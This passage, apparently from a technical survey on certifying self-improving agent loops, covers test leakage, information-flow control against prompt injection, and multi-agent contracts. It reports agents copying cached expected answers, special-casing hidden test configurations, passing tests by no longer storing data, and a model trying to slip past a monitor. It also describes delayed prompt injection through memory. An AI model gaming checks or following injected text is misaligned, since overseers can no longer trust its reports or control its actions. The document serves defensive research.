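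Hidden tests last longer if the agent can't reach or guess them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found cached result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, but the same system scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox. Task instructions can also leak a test. In three of Gallego's tasks, the instructions accidentally mentioned the hidden configuration, and several models wrote special code for it. After Gallego removed the mention, that code disappeared, and one program's speed in the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original.

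Limited feedback keeps a test set useful for longer but may not give the model enough information to fix a mistake. One compromise is to show the model full error messages from an open set but only "accepted" or "rejected" from a hidden set. Dwork and colleagues' *Thresholdout* algorithm works similarly. If the results on the open and hidden data agree, it only confirms the agreement. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added, but only a limited number of times.

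Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, combined accept-or-reject feedback with thresholds that become stricter as the number of possible histories grows. In 30 runs of 200 passes each, with 2,000 test examples, a loop that kept the best-scoring version accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement. Their method accepted no such changes, and the final systems were about equally accurate. The proposing model was small and the task was ordinary data classification, so the result mainly supports the statistical method.

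### What each kind of checker can miss

Checkers differ in what they overlook, and a loop will tend to move towards whatever that is.

| Checker | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Harm that the formal specification leaves out or describes wrongly |
| Static analyser | Harm that matches none of its rules, or that lies on a path it doesn't follow |
| Tests | Failures on inputs or combinations that nobody tried |
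| Model judge | Any kind of error, including errors it would notice in a different context |

A sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, so retrying with feedback can't lead it to accept output that violates the property as stated. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly optimised lean-zip, a compression program. After each change, Lean had to confirm that decompressing a file still returned the original. The agents made lean-zip faster than a comparable program written in Rust. The proof doesn't limit memory use, and lean-zip used more memory than other libraries. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests.

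Someone still has to write the specification. nikomatsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, expects that programmers will often leave this to agents, and notes that some requirements are hard to state formally, such as displaying a warning prominently. For these, nikomatsakis has the agent record its reasons and the code it relied on. Ordinary software checks that the record exists and that the code hasn't changed since. The reasons remain unchecked until a person or another agent reviews them.

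Model judges can assess such requirements directly, but their errors are the hardest to bound. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites about 80% agreement between model judges and people. It also cites evidence that the judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A model that revises its work using such a judge's scores can raise them just by writing more.

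### The repair loop with an imperfect gate

If the repair loop has to rely on the original gate, the loop's author needs evidence that the 10% miss rate holds on late passes as well as early ones. If feedback raises the miss rate to 50%, the risk over 20 passes is 40%, the same as for tangled code. Without evidence about later passes, the cautious assumption is that the gate eventually misses every unsafe edit. The failure rate per pass is then 5%, the rate at which the model proposes unsafe edits, and the risk over 20 passes is 64%.

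The most direct evidence comes from the edits that the gate accepted in real runs. If people examine a random sample of 600 and find no missing checks, the share of bad edits is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. A separate sample from the later passes, which should include runs on hard tasks, would show whether that share is rising. The reviewers' findings should stay out of the loop, like any other hidden test results.

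## Stopping untrusted text from gaining authority as it recirculates

So far, the repair loop has read only its own code and tests. Suppose it is now also allowed to read a public bug tracker, where anyone can write, and keep a file of notes. On one pass, the model summarises a bug report in the notes. Several passes later, it reads the notes and acts on them. By then, any suggestion a stranger made in the report looks like the agent's own conclusion.

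Untrusted text that gains authority as it recirculates is a delayed form of *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Schneier and Raghavan point out in Schneier on Security that language models have no way to mark some of their input as less privileged. Deleting the agent's memory removes the contamination but also removes useful context.

A defence that checks each pass separately can't trace a suggestion from an earlier pass to its source. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives an example in which an agent saves a financial forecast to memory in one session and puts it into a report in the next. A monitor that starts with the second session observes only an agent reading its own memory.

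### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow tracking doesn't require anyone to recognise hostile text. Software outside the model gives every item in the state a trust label, according to three rules:

1. An item from outside gets the trust level of its source.
2. An output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs.
3. An action runs only if everything that influenced it has at least the trust level that the action requires.

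*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an item as tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted item, so taint carries through any number of steps. Confidentiality labels work similarly, except that an output is as restricted as its most restricted input. For instance, a summary of two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

Suppose the repair loop may change the server's settings only on trusted grounds, and that it empties the model's context after each pass:

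| Pass | The model reads | It produces | Label with tracking | Label if tracking restarts each pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's task (trusted) and a bug report (untrusted) | A note | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | The code (trusted) and the note | A repair plan | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The plan | A request to change the settings | Untrusted, so refused | Trusted, so allowed |

In the last column, the software treats the note as an ordinary local file on pass 2 and trusts it by default.

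Tracking maintains the invariant that no item has a higher trust level than any source that could have influenced it. Every pass preserves this if the software tracks all the inputs and the model can't edit the labels. The starting labels also have to be right.

### Where the labels settle

If the state has n items, there are k trust levels, and labels can only fall, each item's label changes at most k − 1 times. The whole state therefore has at most n(k − 1) label changes, however long the loop runs. With 32 files and two trust levels, the limit is 32 changes. After the last change, the labels stay at an order-based fixed point, because lowering the trust of an input never raises the trust of an output. The bound doesn't limit the number of passes this takes, since a loop might run for a long time before it first reads an untrusted bug report. The bound also grows if the loop keeps creating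 files.

Often the labels settle with nearly everything marked untrusted, mainly because everything the model writes depends on its context. If the context carries over between passes and each pass has a 10% chance of adding an untrusted item, only 12% of runs still have a trusted context after 20 passes. In the rest, every file the model rewrites becomes untrusted too. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, calls this "taint explosion".

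Enforcing the labels can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, an older model. It completed 93.3% of tasks in the messaging application Slack without enforcement, and 20.0% when software enforced the labels.

More detailed labels slow the build-up of memory marked untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that using one label for a whole session is sound, but a single web excerpt can then make most of the agent's memory unusable. AgentKernel instead labels each memory according to the sources that support it. If the software identifies those sources wrongly, an untrusted memory can receive a trusted label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, treats identifying sources correctly as an open problem because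 models paraphrase and combine their inputs.

A label can safely rise when trusted content completely replaces untrusted content, for example when the software restores a file from a trusted backup. The loop can also start a new context that contains only trusted items. Once labels can rise, the limit of n(k − 1) changes no longer applies, but the invariant still holds.

### Quarantine and short answers

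Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants three emails summarized and the summary sent as a Slack message. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable. The planning model then calls the messaging tool to send the contents of that variable. Because the planning model never reads the emails, its choice of tool and recipient remains trusted. The summary is still untrusted, and a hostile email could make it misleading.

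This works only if the plan doesn't depend on the content of the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planning model needs input on whether one does. The quarantined model can send it a yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. A choice from a list of n options carries at most log₂ n bits.

Those bits add up in a loop, as feedback from a reused test set does. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select among about a million courses of action.

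### Why each endorsement needs its own justification

To act on such an answer, the loop needs an *endorsement*, a decision to treat an untrusted item as trusted. Whether this is justified depends on what each possible answer would let the loop do, not just on how many answers there are. Suppose a quarantined model reads a bug report and identifies which of five failing tests it concerns. Endorsing that answer is easy to justify because the loop is allowed to work on any of the five tests, so an outsider can influence only the order of repairs. If the question were "Can this change skip human review?", there would be only two possible answers, but a "yes" would remove a safeguard.

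An endorsement raises an item's trust label without changing its content, and everything derived from that item can then be trusted too. Tracking labels can't show that an endorsement is safe, so the certificate should list every point where the loop can endorse something, the actions each one can affect, and why every value it lets through is acceptable for those actions.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make endorsement an explicit instruction in a small programming language for agents, so a reviewer can find every use. They prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the language's separate guarantee about secrets. Attacks on their agent failed in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks. In those two runs, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and an attacker had changed the file. Refusing to endorse the file's contents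 blocks the attack but also makes the task impossible.

A person can also endorse an action, but frequent requests make them less attentive. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Flowsh is a command line for agents that asks for approval only when the labels don't show that an action is safe. It needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee. An approved file change keeps its untrusted label, so approval doesn't make the file's contents trusted on later passes.

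### CaMeL

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planning model writes a program for the whole task, and an interpreter runs it. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the planning model must write the program before it sees any tool's output, so developers have to document what each tool returns. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and it checks a policy before every tool call.

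CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the evidence for its safeguards comes from benchmark results and recommends a formal proof. Garby and colleagues found cases in which information escapes the tracking, one of which directly involves feedback. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the error messages to the planning model and requests a new program. The code that manages these retries runs outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on the previous one. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

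CaMeL's labels persist from step to step within a program but not from one attempt to the next. They belong to the interpreter's variables, so carrying them into a later session would require a separate store.

Garby and colleagues also measured the effect on task completion, using 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and running each task three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Their own agent, which always enforces its labels, completed 75%. With so few tasks, all these percentages are uncertain by roughly 20 points or more.

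Their agent handles retries differently. It rehearses its program in a simulated world where all the data is trusted, corrects any mistakes there, and only then runs the program on real data. A machine-checked proof shows that every program written in the language, including those with loops, satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, and it assumes that developers label the data sources correctly.

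### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, works one tool call at a time, so it can adapt its plan as it goes. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would worsen the conversation's label.

Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called *explicit secrecy*, which means that changing the secret data cannot change what the agent writes to public places, as long as the agent takes the same steps. An observer may still learn something about the secret from the steps the agent takes. The researchers chose this property because full noninterference would in effect forbid any public output after the agent had read a secret. The proof treats the model as deterministic. To keep untrusted data from triggering important actions, FIDES relies on its policy check, which can refuse an action if such data influenced it.

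The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, provided no confidential data leaks. FIDES gained nothing there from hiding text in variables, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. After Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's scoring errors, 21 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none with them on.

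FIDES keeps its labels from pass to pass within a session, but in the forecast example from *Ghost in the Agent*, it lost track of the origin once the first session ended. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives both rewriting by a model and the end of a session. Developers can run MemLineage underneath FIDES, and they may well need something like it, since Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework for building agents.

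### Tether

An agent that uses a command line is harder to track, because a short command can start a script that reads and writes many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records what it does. It translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", checks them against a policy written in Lean, and saves the changes only if the policy allows every action. For example, an agent may upload a public report, but Tether refuses the same command after the agent copies confidential data into that report.

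Sistla and colleagues proved that seven invariants of their policy hold for runs of any length. One is that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading untrusted or sensitive data. The proofs are about the simple actions, so they apply to the real system only if Tether translates every command correctly. To test the translation, the team generated random sequences of file operations and had another model try to get past the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the faults it exposed.

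They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. These false-alarm rates don't measure how many tasks an agent would complete, because in a live run it could have responded to the refusal. The rates may also be too low, since the team used benchmark runs to refine the policy. The scope excludes background processes and databases, which a stricter policy can only block. It also excludes harm that depends on the contents of a permitted file, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit.

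Tether's labels persist across commands, however many files the data passes through. The label on the agent's context can only become more restrictive, so the build-up of restrictions remains a problem. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opened secret files the agent may not have needed.

### Keeping labels between sessions

Kim and colleagues note that the Tether paper doesn't describe how labels survive the end of a session or a restart of the monitor. Flowsh stores labels in the file system alongside each file, where the agent's commands can't change them. More generally, Wu and colleagues show in *Safety Does Not Compose* that keeping safety records across passes can support bounds on a whole run that can't be supported if the records are reset on each pass.

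Persistent labels also keep restricting the agent in later work. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, some of which spanned several sessions, and ran each task three times. With nobody available to approve actions, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. With an approver who always made the right decision, it completed 27 of those 33. Real approvers make mistakes, so whoever writes a certificate can't assume both that completion rate and perfect security.

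In the repair loop, the software should store the notes file's label where the model can't edit it, and restore the label whenever the loop restarts. The exact gate protects the validation module regardless of what the model has read, so this protection doesn't depend on labels. Labels are needed for actions the gate doesn't check, such as changing the server's settings.

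## Combining the guarantees of several agents and nested loops

Suppose a team replaces the repair loop's gate with a second model, the reviewer. The first model, the writer, proposes each edit, and the reviewer accepts it or sends it back with comments. The team also runs the repair loop once for each of ten planned features, which puts a loop inside a loop. Certifying the parts separately and combining the results would save work.

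### Conditions for chaining contracts

Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which agent A can hand its work to agent B and both contracts still count:

1. A's output has the type that B expects. A reviewer that expects a list of changed lines can't use a paragraph describing them.
2. A's guarantee, together with a condition on the transfer itself (the *handoff invariant*), implies B's assumption. If the reviewer assumes that the code compiles, the writer must guarantee it, and the transfer must deliver the version that compiled.
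3. A's rules permit no action that B's rules forbid.
4. If A has to recover from a violation, the state afterwards still meets B's assumption. A writer that restores old code must also restore the matching test results.

The chain then satisfies a combined contract, which contains A's preconditions and both agents' invariants and rules.

The third condition rules out some sensible designs, such as a writer that may edit files paired with a reviewer that may only read them. This happens because the combined contract applies both agents' rules to every action in the chain. A certificate that ties each rule to a particular agent avoids the problem.

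Bhardwaj's argument shows only that each agent's invariants hold while that agent runs. Suppose the writer guarantees that every validation check is present, and a formatting agent guarantees only that the code follows a style guide. The formatter can delete a check without breaching its own contract, even if all four conditions hold. A property that has to last for the whole run therefore needs to be in every agent's contract.

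If B's output returns to A, the certificate needs the same conditions for the handoff from B to A. Induction over passes then proves safety properties as it does for a single agent, provided the first state meets A's assumption. Messages between agents also need a traceable source. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* covers only single agents and identifies its most important extension as a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

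After a failed run, someone has to find out which contract broke. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a method that turns rules about tool calls, such as a rule that every refund needs prior approval, into small state machines. These distinguish a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, so anyone reading the log can tell whether the authorisation service gave the refund agent bad data or the agent itself misbehaved. Each contract describes one agent, and Xiao and colleagues call the method a first step towards composing contracts.

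### Multiplying success rates

Agents usually meet their contracts only with some probability. If A succeeds with probability p(A), B with probability p(B) and the handoff with probability p(h), Bhardwaj's bound for the chain is

P(the whole chain succeeds) ≥ p(A) · p(B) · p(h).

With five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, this gives 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 71%.

The multiplication requires a fifth condition, independence. Once the handoff has succeeded, B's chance of success must not depend on whether A met its contract. Two copies of one model probably violate this condition, because they make the same kinds of mistakes.

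Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the condition in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so no model judge could make the failures look related. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

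| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

At least one of the two identical agents failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of them. Using a different model reduced the dependence, but most of it remained. Some missions may be hard for all three models.

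The last column misleadingly suggests that a second company makes matters worse. The smaller Mistral model often failed alone, which lowers the overlap. The *odds ratio* avoids this problem. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It was about 784 for identical models, 131 for different models from one company and 107 for different companies. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Before the experiment, the team predicted that dependence would fall at each step, but they report that this held only for the change of model.

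Part of the 90% may come from the handoff, since bad work by the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But the effect also appeared in smaller experiments where agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's work. In these, two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed.

These were small models with high failure rates, so the percentages won't carry over to current frontier agents. In a further test, the first agent was Grok 4.5, which failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still Mistral Small, failed on the same 33, but its overall failure rate was only 5.9%, probably because it usually received better input.

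### Dependence helps a series and harms redundancy

A *series* succeeds only if every component does, while a *redundant* design needs only one success, as when a reviewer is meant to catch a writer's mistakes. If two agents tend to fail on the same missions, a series benefits because more missions have no failure at all. A redundant design suffers because the second agent is less likely to succeed when the first fails.

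For the two identical agents, multiplying the success rates predicts that both succeed on 38% of missions, but both actually succeeded on 59.7%. For redundancy, multiplying the failure rates predicts that both fail on 14.6% of missions, but both actually failed on 36.3%, about two and a half times as many. Bhardwaj had earlier warned that the product is too optimistic for a series of agents that share a model, but the later paper shows that it is too cautious for a series.

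This holds only when the agents' successes are positively dependent. If two agents share one budget, the first may succeed by using up what the second needs. Multiplying their success probabilities then overstates the chance that both succeed in series.

In the repair loop, the writer's edits are unsafe 5% of the time. If the reviewer misses 10% of unsafe edits in general, multiplying the two rates gives a failure rate of 0.5% per pass. In the experiment, however, the second copy of the model failed on 92% of the missions where the first had failed. A reviewer that missed 92% of the writer's unsafe edits would let one through on 4.6% of passes. Over 20 passes the risk would be 61%, almost the same as the 64% without a gate. Reviewing an edit is a different task from writing one, so the reviewer's real miss rate may be much lower, but the certificate's author has to measure it on unsafe edits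 that this writer produced. A reviewer running on a different model is a better default.

### Bounds that don't assume independence

The *Three-Layer* position paper uses the simplest remedy, which is to measure the second agent's success rate only among runs where the first succeeded, as with the per-pass failure rate. For the two identical agents, the product is then 60.6% × 98.6% = 59.7%, the exact answer. The team has to measure these rates with the components working together and remeasure them whenever it replaces a model. The paper also warns that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard confidence intervals may not apply to individual steps.

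Sometimes only the separate success rates are known. The union bound on the failures then gives, for m components,

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This is the *Fréchet bound*. For four components at 75%, it gives 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. No better bound is possible from those four numbers, because each component could fail on a different quarter of the missions. Independence would give 32%. For four components at 99%, the bound is a more useful 96%.

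Data on how often components succeed together can raise the lower bound on how often they all succeed. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions. The Fréchet lower bound from these rates alone is zero. If each pair also succeeds together on 46.5% of missions, then the missions where the first and second agents succeed and those where the first and third succeed both fall within the 60% where the first succeeds. These two sets must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of missions, and all three agents succeed on that overlap.

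Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with a *linear program*, a method for finding the smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Four agents that each succeed or fail have 2⁴ = 16 possible joint outcomes. The program treats the probabilities of these outcomes as unknowns, requires them to fit the measurements within sampling error, and finds the lowest possible probability that all four succeed.

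They applied it to four copies of one model on 717 missions. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55%, with 95% confidence, on the rate at which all four succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of missions, and most of the remaining gap is due to sampling error. With exact measurements, the same constraints would place that rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

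The method is meant for systems that nobody has run from end to end. In this experiment, all four agents had worked on the same missions, so a standard lower confidence bound on the observed 53.3% would have been about 50%. A team that can run the complete system should do that instead.

A fitted statistical model of the dependence can be worse than no model. In the three-agent example, a Gaussian copula, which is a common choice, estimates that all three agents succeed on 39% of missions, but the true figure could be 33% with the same single and pair rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that case. The model's lower bound was supposed to be valid 95% of the time, but it was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions. With 2,000 missions it was valid in 1% of trials, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong estimate. The linear program's lower bound was valid in every trial.

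### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines different kinds of evidence about physical systems with learned components, such as a car's emergency brake. If one contract holds on at least a fraction p₁ of runs with confidence c₁, and another holds on at least p₂ with confidence c₂, then both hold on at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs with confidence c₁c₂. For example, if two contracts each hold on at least 99% of runs with 99.9% confidence, both hold on at least 98% of runs with 99.8% confidence.

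The rule allows the components to fail together, but it assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Tests that share a data set could violate this assumption. Replacing c₁c₂ with c₁ + c₂ − 1 removes it and still gives 99.8% in this example.

The tool also accepts Lean proofs and outside guarantees, which reduces the testing needed. As an invented example, suppose a proof based on the sensor makers' guarantees covers the 80% of drives in clear conditions, and tests show 95% success in the rest. The overall success rate is then at least 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99%. A team could treat the repair loop similarly, proving that certain edits can't affect the validation checks and testing the gate on the other edits.

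The emergency brake is in a feedback loop, since braking changes what the sensors detect next. Vin and colleagues deal with this by simulating complete drives of finite length. Their rule requires both results to refer to the same distribution of drives. A new controller leads the car into different situations, so earlier test results for the unchanged sensors may no longer apply, although a proof that covers every possible drive still does.

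### Unrolling a loop

Bhardwaj and colleagues define their certificates on graphs without cycles. Unrolling the repair loop gives such a graph, with 20 copies of one model. Each pass can succeed or fail, so the linear program has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 unknowns. They used it for at most four agents and say that a 50-stage pipeline is infeasible. Splitting a long chain into groups would make the program smaller but the result less precise, and they have not measured by how much.

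Data would also be scarce. Twenty passes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the repair loop has a 25% chance of finishing on each pass, only 0.4% of runs reach pass 20, so combinations that include late passes would almost never occur.

Dependence between passes is usually less dangerous than dependence within a pass. The passes form a series, since a run is safe only if every pass is clean, and failures that cluster in the same runs tend to leave more runs safe overall. Within each pass, the writer and reviewer form a redundant pair, and multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk if they tend to fail on the same edits. A certificate can therefore treat the pair as one component, measure how often an unsafe edit gets past both, and use the conditional product rule from one pass to the next.

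### The small-gain theorem

Success rates don't describe errors that vary in size. Control engineers can bound such errors in a feedback loop by using the gain of each component. A component has *gain* γ if the size of its output is at most γ times the size of its input, plus a constant β. In 1966, George Zames proved the *small-gain theorem*, which says that if two components feed each other and γ₁γ₂ < 1, the errors in the loop stay within a bound set by the outside errors and the constants. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) contains a short proof that Lean has checked.

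Suppose one agent maintains code and another maintains its documentation, and each reads the other's work. Let x be the number of errors in the code and y the number in the documentation. Outside sources cause three errors in the code. Each documentation error causes at most 0.8 code errors, and each code error causes at most 0.5 documentation errors:

x ≤ 3 + 0.8y and y ≤ 0.5x.

Substituting the second into the first gives x ≤ 3 + 0.4x, so x ≤ 3/0.6 = 5 and y ≤ 2.5. Each trip through both agents shrinks an error by a factor of 0.4, the product of the gains.

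If each agent can also add one error of its own (β = 1), the bound on x rises to (3 + 0.8 + 1)/0.6 = 8. One of the gains may exceed one if the product of the gains stays below one. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the product is 0.8 and x is at most 15 without the constants. With gains of 2 and 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the theorem gives no bound. The errors might still stay small, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

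A pipeline has no such threshold. Koomullil multiplies the gains along a pipeline to find how large a disturbance at the start can be without changing any later decision. For 20 stages, each with a gain of 1.1 and the same safety margin, the disturbance can be up to 16% of that margin. With more such stages, this limit shrinks towards zero. Lean has checked the result for two stages, but not yet for longer pipelines.

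A language model's gain is hard to measure because there is no good way to measure the size of an error in meaning. The *Three-Layer* position paper notes that nobody has yet supplied a suitable measure of distance between language model outputs, and that similar texts can mean very different things. Inserting "not" into an instruction, for example, can reverse a whole plan. Tests also give only a lower bound on a gain, as they do for a contraction factor.

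The choice of the constant β can also hide the problem. Any model with a limit on output length has a gain of zero if β is set to the largest error that fits within the limit. A zero gain obtained this way is correct but useless, so a certificate that states a gain must also state β.

Software can enforce limits on some gains that nobody can measure. A scheduler could let the writer pass on at most one task for every two it receives, and let the reviewer return at most four for every five it receives. If 30 tasks reach the writer from outside, the writer handles at most 50 tasks and the reviewer at most 25, whatever the models do. This bounds the amount of work but doesn't guarantee its quality.

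A loop with a known gain can become a component of a larger loop. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) derives such bounds for systems built through repeated series, parallel and feedback connections. In the documentation example, the inner loop multiplies outside errors by up to 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A third agent that reads the code and feeds errors back to the coding agent would therefore need a gain below 0.6. Ponomarev's method is for linear systems, and language models are not linear.

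### A loop inside a loop

When the repair loop runs once for each of ten features, each complete repair run is one pass of the outer loop, so the repair loop's certificate provides the outer loop's per-pass guarantee. If each run loses a validation check with probability at most 2.0%, then by the union bound the probability of losing one in any of the ten runs is at most 20%. To keep the total at most 1%, each run would need a risk of at most 0.1%. With the exact gate, the risk for the protected module is zero in both loops.

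The caps also multiply. Ten repair runs of at most 20 passes each allow up to 200 passes, and an outer loop that repeats the whole project ten times raises the limit to 2,000.

An inner loop's certificate applies only if its assumptions hold every time the loop starts. In the earlier example where tidy code can become tangled, a repair run that starts with tidy code has a risk of 3.6%. But each run starts with the code that the previous one left, which is usually tangled after a few features. The total risk over ten runs is therefore about 53%, rather than the 31% obtained by applying 3.6% to every run. The author should either certify the inner loop for the worst state in which it can start, or make tidy code part of the invariant that the outer loop checks between runs.

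Small permitted changes add up across repair runs, as they did with the growing length limit. To limit the total change, the gate has to compare the code with its state before the outer loop's first pass rather than at the start of each repair run.

Reusing a certificate, however, does not lower the statistical confidence in it. If the inner certificate holds with 95% confidence, ten runs that rely on it share a single 5% chance that its evidence was misleading. Ten different inner loops with separate evidence would each add their own 5% chance, and the union bound would guarantee only 50% confidence that all ten certificates hold.

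A shared budget stops the caps from multiplying. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies conservation laws to delegation, so that an agent can't hand out more resources than it has. The ten repair runs need about 40 passes on average. If they share a pool of 60 passes instead of having 20 each, the risk bound based only on the cap and the 0.5% failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. The pool needs a small reserve because, as *Agent Contracts* notes, halting a model mid-call would require support from its provider.

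## Certifying loops that change their own instructions or code

So far, the update rule F has stayed fixed, with the same prompt, tools and gate on every pass. Many agents can change parts of F. An agent rewrites its own prompt when it saves advice in a file that it reads at the start of every pass, and some agents edit their own source code.

When a loop can change its own instructions or code, F becomes part of the state. The invariant "the application contains every validation check" is no longer inductive, because a pass could leave the application unchanged but install a version of F that deletes a check on the next pass. The invariant must also require that the current version of F is safe and will replace itself only with safe versions.

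Whether a certificate still holds depends on which part the loop can change. The proof for the exact gate requires no assumptions about the model, so the validation module would stay intact even if the repair loop rewrote its prompt on every pass. The 0.5% failure rate, however, applies only to a prompt under which 5% of edits are unsafe. If the loop adopts a prompt that doubles that share, the failure rate becomes 1%, and the risk over 20 passes rises from 9.5% to 18%. Testing the first prompt couldn't reveal this, because the second didn't exist yet. If the loop can edit the gate, the proof for the exact gate no longer holds either.

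### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary routine for its task and a second routine that searches for proofs. The proofs rely on axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes and counts the cost of computation. The second routine generates possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The program then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

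If the machine keeps its current program, it can continue searching, so a rewrite must beat the expected benefit of waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy. The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove with its axioms, time and memory. The proof also covers only utility, so if the utility function leaves out the validation checks, a provably useful rewrite may delete them.

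For agents built on language models, proving that a change will help is not feasible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

### Why a program can't simply trust its successor

Certification also faces a logical problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, which unlimited computing power would not remove. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* using an agent that has a safe default action. An untrusted component can suggest a different action, with a proof in a formal system T that the action is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent follows the suggestion.

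Now suppose the suggestion is to install a new version of the agent, with the same design, the same system T and an equally good default. The obvious argument for accepting it is:

1. The new version will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version will do at least as well as its default.

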